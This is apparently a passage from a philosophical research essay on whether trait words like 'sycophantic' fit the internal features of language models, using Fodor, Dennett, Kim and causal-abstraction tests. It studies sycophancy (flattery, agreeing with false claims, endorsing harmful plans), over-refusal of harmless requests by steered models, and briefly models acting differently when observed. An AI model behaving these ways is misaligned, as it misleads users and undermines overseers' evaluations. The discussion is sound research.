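The least disruptive way to handle a mismatch is to qualify the word. Instead of "sycophantic", a report could use "sycophantic when users object to a correct answer". This keeps the everyday meaning and requires no knowledge of features. But qualifications are easily lost, and headline writers will probably just call the model sycophantic. If a word needs a long list of qualifications, it may also no longer be very useful as a general term.

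Splitting the word makes training results easier to interpret, but the new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. Suppose model X overpraises users in 10% of answers to questions that invite praise and accepts false claims in 30% of answers to questions that contain them. Model Y has the opposite rates. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each model scores 20%. If 80% of the questions invite praise, X scores 14% and Y scores 26%. A single score hides the difference between the models, and their ranking depends on the mix of questions. But anyone who wants one number after splitting the word has to choose weights for the two rates, and two companies may choose different ones.

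Dividing a category can also leave some cases out. *The shared and unique neural correlates* points out that several types of memory, including people's knowledge about themselves, do not fit easily into the standard division between memory for events and general knowledge. Splitting sycophancy into praise and agreement would likewise leave no obvious place for reassurance or for accepting a user's framing.

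Joining words has a different danger, which is losing a distinction that people need. In the invented example with 100 answers, Feature C merged sycophantic answers with polite ones. A single word for both would match the feature perfectly, but a company that trained against it would remove the politeness too. Joining makes more sense for near-synonyms such as "fear" and "anxiety", whose vectors in Claude are similar, because people lose less from losing the distinction. Even then, a user who is anxious about an exam may not want the model to treat them as frightened.

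Replacing a trait word with a coined one avoids misleading associations, but everyone has to learn the new word. Users could not have complained about GPT-4o's flattery with a word they had never heard. A coined word for models also can't be used to compare them with people. Revising an existing word allows the comparison but weakens it. If "sycophantic" no longer implies a self-seeking motive when applied to a chatbot, then calling the chatbot more sycophantic than a salesman compares two different things.

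Finally, researchers can let a word refer to different mechanisms in different models, so that "sycophancy" refers to one mechanism in Gemma and two in Llama. Physicists do something similar with temperature. In a gas, temperature depends on the motion of the molecules, but empty space containing radiation also has a temperature, even without molecules. The two temperatures are still comparable, because heat flows from the hotter to the colder in either case.

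Trait words have no equally good common measure. If each model gets its own definition, a claim that one is less sycophantic than another may have no clear meaning, and researchers will have to investigate every new version again. A fixed set of behavioural tests would let researchers keep comparing models while describing each model's mechanisms separately. Companies that split or redefine a word could also publish the old score with the new ones for a few model generations, so that users can tell a change in the model from a change in the definition.

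## Trait words as descriptions at a coarser level

On the coarser-level reading, a trait word can be sound even when several different features underlie it, just as temperature has different physical bases in a gas and in empty space. The differences between the features don't matter if the answers the word describes are alike in whatever people use the word to predict. This defence predates language models and comes from a dispute over whether psychology has to reduce to physics.

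### Gresham's law

Some everyday knowledge reduces neatly to a more basic science. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, describes cooks who know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste with hydrogen ions, and the contents of the bubbles with carbon dioxide. The cooks' rule then follows from chemistry. If trait words reduced to features in this way, each word would correspond to exactly one feature.

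Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that we shouldn't expect such neat matches in general. His main example is Gresham's law, the principle in economics that bad money drives out good. If pure silver coins and debased ones have the same face value, people spend the debased coins and hoard the silver. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing checks. Each exchange is a physical event, but what they have in common is not physical. A physical definition would have to be a long list:

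x is a monetary exchange if and only if x is P₁ or P₂ or ... or Pₙ

Each P is a physical category, but the whole list is not. A trait word split between two features has a definition of the same form. For example, an answer is sycophantic if and only if feature A or feature B is active.

According to Fodor, if economists treated every physical form of money as a separate kind, their laws would have no exceptions, but they would have nothing general to say about money. Economists and psychologists instead accept exceptions and leave a more basic science to explain them. Suppose a model flatters users about everything except their code, and a researcher traces the exception to one feature. On Fodor's view, the researcher has explained an exception to "the model is sycophantic" without discrediting the word "sycophantic".

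A mixed basis is no evidence that a category is good, though. Fodor mentions things that someone has moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. They have little in common physically, and the category isn't useful to any science. Whether "sycophantic" is more like "money" or the Eiffel Tower category is an empirical question.

### Patterns in noisy data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a way to tell useful descriptions from empty ones. He printed six frames of 900 dots, each with ten rows of ninety. Every row alternated between ten black dots and ten white ones, forming five black bars, but he added random errors to the frames in different amounts. Someone sending a frame to another person can always list all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), or they can describe the bars and list the errors. Dennett counts a pattern as real if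 some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description yet.

With the best possible code, listing the errors takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 bits if 25% are wrong, as in two of Dennett's frames. That is still less than the 900 bits needed to list every dot, so the bars are a real pattern even in those frames. If half the dots are wrong, listing the errors also takes 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

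A trait word can pass this test regardless of how many features underlie it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each of which may contain undeserved praise, agreement with a false claim, both or neither, and each behaviour appears in half of the answers. Recording the two behaviours separately for every answer takes 2,000 bits. If they match in 90% of answers (both present or both absent), recording the praise and the exceptions takes only about 1,470 bits. "Sycophantic" names the pattern that makes this shorter record possible. The pattern would exist even if praise and agreement had separate directions in the model. If the two behaviours matched in only 50% of answers, the record would still take 2,000 bits, and the word would describe nothing beyond the two separate behaviours.

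Dennett calls his position on beliefs "mild realism" and places it between Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Churchland's view that there are no beliefs. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of an object but are useful for predicting how it will move. A precise definition alone does not make such a point useful, as he shows with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Goedecke applies this range of positions to language models in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. He thinks that GPT-4o really is more obsequious than o3, another OpenAI model, although it is unclear which patterns of neurons the word "obsequious" matches.

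An eliminativist can reply that being more concise than a complete list of the data is a low standard. A description in terms of features might be shorter still, or leave fewer errors. Dennett accepts that several descriptions of the same data can pick out real patterns, and that some are more efficient than others. His test can therefore show that a trait word describes a real pattern, but not that it is the best description available. The test also concerns data that someone already has, and a word that summarises last month's conversations well may be a poor guide to next month's.

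### Testing a description by intervention

Researchers can change a language model's activations and test whether a coarse description still gives correct predictions. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a formal version of this test in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It compares the network itself, treated as a low-level causal model, with a high-level causal model that has only a few variables. For example, one variable could be whether a request is of a kind the language model refuses, and another whether the language model refuses it.

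The researcher proposes an alignment, which assigns a cluster of low-level variables to each high-level one. A translation rule maps the values of each cluster to values of its high-level variable. The remaining low-level variables are "forgotten", so they have no counterpart in the high-level model. A coarse description may omit details, but it must be accurate about what it includes.

The usual test is an interchange intervention:

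1. Run the network on a base input, such as a request for a bread recipe, which it answers.
2. Run it on a second input, such as a request for help with a burglary, which it refuses. Record the values of the cluster.
3. Run it on the bread request again, but replace the cluster's values with those from the burglary request.
4. Make the corresponding change in the high-level model, which now predicts a refusal, and check whether the network refuses too.

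*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, treats each match as a piece of evidence for the high-level model. Strictly speaking, an abstraction has to match for every input and every low-level intervention, according to the definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Nobody can check all of these in a large model, and few descriptions would pass if they did. Researchers therefore often measure the degree of abstraction, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives as a proportion:

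degree = matching interchange interventions / all interchange interventions tried

When a trait word covers cases with different underlying features, the most informative swaps are between two of those cases. Suppose a praise feature is active in one sycophantic answer and an agreement feature in another. The high-level model has a single value, "sycophantic", for both, so replacing one feature's activity with the other's should not change anything it predicts. If it predicts only that the user will be pleased, the swap may well pass. If it also predicts that the assistant will give in when the user later disputes a fact, the swap could fail, because praise and agreement may lead to different later behaviour. Whether "sycophantic" is a good abstraction therefore depends on what the high-level model is meant to predict.

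### Jade and the two-basis example

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) that a category with a mixed basis may be useless for prediction. His example was jade, a word that covers two minerals with different chemical compositions, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist finds a property in a thousand samples of jade, all of them jadeite. This gives little reason to expect the property in nephrite, so "jade" is not projectible, meaning that findings about some samples can't be reliably extended to others. Kim thought that psychological categories with mixed physical bases would have the same defect, and that psychology might have to divide into separate sciences for the different bases.

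Even jade is projectible for some purposes, however. Both minerals are tough enough for fine carving, so a carver can rely on the word even though a chemist can't. Whether Kim's objection holds therefore depends on which property people want to predict.

Suppose readers label 400 of a model's answers sycophantic. Feature A is active in 300 of them and feature B in the other 100. Someone wants to use the label to predict whether the model will endorse a harmful plan later in the same conversation.

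| | Rate after A | Rate after B | Overall, 300 A and 100 B | Overall, 100 A and 300 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rates | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.605 | 0.615 |
| Different rates | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.275 |

If the rates are similar, a person who knows only that an answer was sycophantic can estimate the probability of a harmful endorsement as 0.605. That estimate is still close when the mix of A and B reverses, since the true probability is then 0.615. If the rates are different, an estimate of 0.625 looks just as good at first, but the true probability is only 0.275 after the mix reverses. The word "sycophantic" is therefore safe to use only when the rates are similar.

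In general, if a share q of the cases has basis A, and the later behaviour follows A at rate a and B at rate b, the overall rate is

q·a + (1 − q)·b

When the share changes from q to q′, the overall rate changes by (q′ − q)(a − b). A divided trait word gives bad predictions about a group only if the mix changes and the two rates differ. Even with a steady mix, it can predict a single conversation poorly, since the overall rate of 0.625 is far from both 0.80 and 0.10.

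The overall rates, 0.605 and 0.625, are too close to tell the two cases apart. A researcher has to measure what follows A and B separately, or wait for the mix of A and B to change. The mix could change because the model gets different users, but training is a more worrying cause. If a company trains the model until A disappears, only the answers with B remain, and the rate goes to 0.62 in the case with similar rates and 0.10 in the other. A company may therefore make the word unreliable by trying to reduce what it describes.

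Measured rates are also uncertain. With 300 and 100 cases, a difference of 0.02 is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.13 at the usual 95% level. The overall rate could therefore change by up to 6.5 percentage points when the mix reverses. Establishing that the word is as safe as it looks would take more data.

Kim's objection also leaves it puzzling that mixed categories ever support predictions. Physically different things could easily have followed different laws at every level, so it needs explaining when they share a law at some level. Fodor continued to defend mixed categories in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* (1997), where he asked, in answering Kim, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" Loewer takes up that question in *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009).

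For language models, training could be part of the explanation. If training rewards answers that please human raters, it may reinforce both praise and agreement because both please them. We would then expect the two behaviours to have similar effects on users' ratings of the model. We would have much less reason to expect similar effects on its accuracy or its tendency to endorse harmful plans, because training did not select the behaviours for those effects.

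Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticizes Fodor's side for a different reason. Many philosophers thought mixed bases refuted the claim that physics can explain everything the special sciences explain, and Sober argues that they don't. If he is right, features could explain every sycophantic answer even though no feature matches the word "sycophantic". The coarser-level reading is compatible with this, because it only requires that the word also support some predictions.

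### Words that depend on combinations

The defence so far has assumed that features A and B split the word "sycophantic". In that case the word is a coarsening of the features, and someone can apply it correctly just by ignoring the difference between A and B. The word is harder to defend in merges and cross-cuts. When the same feature is active in both a sycophantic answer and a polite one, ignoring differences between features will not separate the two answers.

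But a combination of features can still determine the word. Feature D in the earlier example with 100 answers was active on 20 of the 40 sycophantic answers and 20 of the other 60. Suppose D is a feature for agreeing with the user. Add a feature E for false claims by the user and a feature F for excessive praise, with the following results:

| Answers | D: agreement | E: false claim | F: praise | Sycophantic? |
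|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | active | active | – | yes |
| 20 | active | – | – | no |
| 20 | – | active | – | no |
| 20 | – | – | active | yes |
| 20 | – | – | – | no |

Features D and E both cross-cut "sycophantic", and each is nearly useless on its own for identifying sycophantic answers. But all the answers where both are active are sycophantic, and none of those where D is active alone are. The rule "D and E, or F" sorts all 100 answers correctly. A researcher who examined the features one at a time would find that D and E cross-cut the word and might wrongly conclude that the word was unsound.

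This defence requires at least that when two answers have the same active features, the trait word applies to both or to neither. That condition is far too easy to meet, because twenty features can be on or off in more than a million patterns, and a dictionary of 100,000 features will give almost every answer its own pattern. Some rule about features would then pick out any set of answers, even an arbitrary one such as those written on a Tuesday. The rule must therefore also be short and work on answers that weren't used to find it. This is close to Dennett's requirement, because a rule as long as a list of the answers would be no improvement on the list.

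Goedecke warns of the same problem with probes. He doesn't know German well enough to recognise verbs, but a mind-reader who did could combine his brain's responses to the right strings of letters into a pattern for German verbs, and the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's. Goedecke therefore recommends simple probes and says we should trust a pattern only if changing it also changes what the model does. The probe that detects both factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama is a simple combination, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses that combination.

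Some words may also depend on how features relate to one another, which a list of active features leaves out. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that concepts for killing and for humans could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Flattery could raise a similar problem, since a model might praise the user's essay and mock a rival's, or do the reverse, with features for praise, mockery, the user and the rival active in both cases. To tell the answers apart, a rule would also have to specify whom the praise is for. Chalmers mentions work by Feng and colleagues on how models bind a name to a country, so researchers may be able to recover some of these relations.

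Merges also create a problem for causal abstraction. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes a "localist" assumption that the clusters for different high-level variables do not overlap. Suppose feature C is active in both sycophantic and polite answers. Under this assumption, a researcher who wants "sycophantic" and "polite" as separate variables can assign C to only one of them. If C is assigned to "sycophantic", replacing C's value will also change how polite the language model's answers are, and the high-level model will fail to predict this.

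The researcher could look for new directions that separate the two traits, such as C combined with a second signal, or use a single variable with four values: neither trait, politeness only, sycophancy only, and both. With the single variable, the alignment works, but the two words no longer stand for separate causes in the model. People could still use both words, much as they use "north" and "east" to describe a single position, but they could not assume that a company can change one trait without changing the other.

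### Behaviour first

In their May 2026 draft *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede argue that research on language models should begin with how the models behave in varied situations. They criticize a method for finding beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers using it to find beliefs, for example, list the properties a belief should have, look for an internal state with those properties, and conclude that the model has beliefs if they find one.

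Friedman and Duede object that too many states will fit such a description. In philosophy, to accept a claim is to treat it as a basis for action, which one can do without believing it. During a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances guide behaviour and have to be fairly consistent, so a probe for what a model "takes to be true" could find either. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the situation, since beliefs should respond to evidence, while acceptances also vary with what is at stake.

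They borrow a comparison from a 2017 paper by Krakauer and other neuroscientists, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Researchers have to know that birds fly, and that they do it by flapping their wings, before they can work out what feathers contribute. For a language model, Friedman and Duede suggest varying four things:

- the model's training and standing instructions
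- the kind of prompt
- the tools the model can use
- how much of the earlier conversation it has available

They also ask for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. To test for sycophancy, a user can assert a claim that the model reliably rejects when nobody has expressed an opinion. This is a much better test than having the user assert something true, which is not severe because an honest model would agree too.

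Friedman and Duede write about beliefs, desires and intentions, but their approach suits trait words at least as well, since people learn words like "sycophantic" from behaviour. It also restricts the use of these words, because they warn that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They regard the resulting slow progress as an advantage. On that view, a company that has tested a chatbot's sycophancy only in casual conversation is not yet justified in applying the word to the same model when it edits files or sends emails.

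But the two-basis example shows why behaviour may not be enough. With 300 cases of A and 100 of B, a behavioural test finds an overall rate near 0.6 whether the word is safe or not. More varied tests would eventually reveal the difference, but there are far too many possible contexts to try. Researchers who know about features A and B can choose contexts in which B is common. Friedman and Duede do not reject such work, and they acknowledge the further difficulty that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

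### Several explanations at once

Chalmers is more optimistic about explaining models through their internal states. He proposes "thought logging", a system that would record a model's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes over time. He expects researchers to start with everyday categories such as belief and desire and refine them into more precise ones. He therefore accepts a good deal of revision without concluding that the old categories were worthless.

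Chalmers also gives three reasons why a full account of a model's algorithm would not make higher-level descriptions unnecessary. People might be unable to understand it. It might predict what the model does without explaining why. And it might miss generalizations, as a complete physical history of every payment would miss Gresham's law. He calls himself an explanatory pluralist and grants that the algorithmic account will often predict better. On this view, a feature and a trait word can both be useful, and the fact that they group answers differently isn't a defect in either.

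Chalmers thinks sycophancy is more like a disposition or a character trait than a concept, because a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. He says the published results don't make clear whether the sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active because the model is behaving sycophantically or because it represents sycophancy, perhaps as an explicit goal. If the feature stands for the concept, we should not expect it to match the trait, since a novelist, for example, can write a convincing flatterer without being one. Some mismatches may therefore arise because the trait word describes a disposition while the feature represents the concept of it.

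### Whether features are lower down

Calling trait words descriptions at a coarser level assumes that features are the finer parts of what people describe. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives some reasons to doubt this for word meanings, though not for traits. Holism, as Grindrod uses the term, is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they represent words with similar meanings as nearby points in a space. Features suggest a rival picture in which the meaning of "king" consists of parts such as masculine, royal and leader.

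Rebuilding an activation from features does not show that the features are parts of its meaning. Grindrod imagines printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting every sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical and could be reused to build many words, but they would have no meaning. Many real features do have a recognisable meaning, so Grindrod also looks at what they represent. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, only four features in a small model's dictionary made a noticeable contribution. One of them represented forms of "grow", which leaves little for the other three to add. Random samples from larger dictionaries include features for roofing materials, air conditioning and pilots' credentials, which are too specialised to be basic elements of thought.

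Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units with the same standing as words. If that also holds for traits, then "sycophantic" and a praise feature belong to two overlapping vocabularies, and a mismatch between them is no more of a problem than one between English and French. That would undermine the requirement that trait words match features. But it would weaken the comparison with economics and physics, because Fodor's argument depends on every monetary exchange being a physical event.

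However, a steering experiment can show that a feature influences an answer even if the feature is not a basic part of meaning. The causal version of the coarser-level reading requires only this influence, since an alignment can use any low-level variables that make the interventions match. Beckmann and Queloz are also interested in causes when they describe "parallel mechanisms", which they regard as a sign that language models understand things in a radically different way from people. If several mechanisms operate in the same model, a trait word may need a separate check for each use.

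### Refusal as a test

Refusal is a good test of the defence because it has many directions that act much like one control. Adding any of the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma made the model refuse almost everything. This resembles the case with similar rates, because the mix of directions could change a good deal without much affecting predictions of whether the model will refuse. However, some differences in strength may not show when refusal rates are near 100%.

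The same directions can be a poor basis for other predictions. Suppose a user responds to a refusal by supplying more details. If the model refused because the request was incomplete, it will presumably now help. If it refused to assist with a burglary, a description of the house should not lead it to help. The rates of help after these two kinds of refusal could easily be as far apart as 0.80 and 0.10. An operator who used refusal counts to predict how many conversations would end well would then need to count the two kinds separately.

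The experiments do not fully test causal abstraction. Steering may push the activations outside their usual range, whereas an interchange intervention uses values the model computed for a real prompt. Adding the directions also shows only that they can cause refusals. A fuller test would replace the values from a refused request with those from an answered one and check that the model answers. It would also swap values between two requests that the model refuses for different reasons and check that the model still refuses both.

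Qwen's direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, so the single control has at least one apparent exception. Fodor allows for exceptions but expects them to have lower-level explanations. In this case, the steering may have been too weak. If Qwen instead handles incomplete requests by a separate mechanism, the trait word still describes the behavior users see but no longer corresponds to one control in that model.

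The everyday phrase "refuses a lot" describes the shared control well, but "cautious" fits less well. That word usually means holding back when there is some danger, and the steered Gemma refused harmless requests too.
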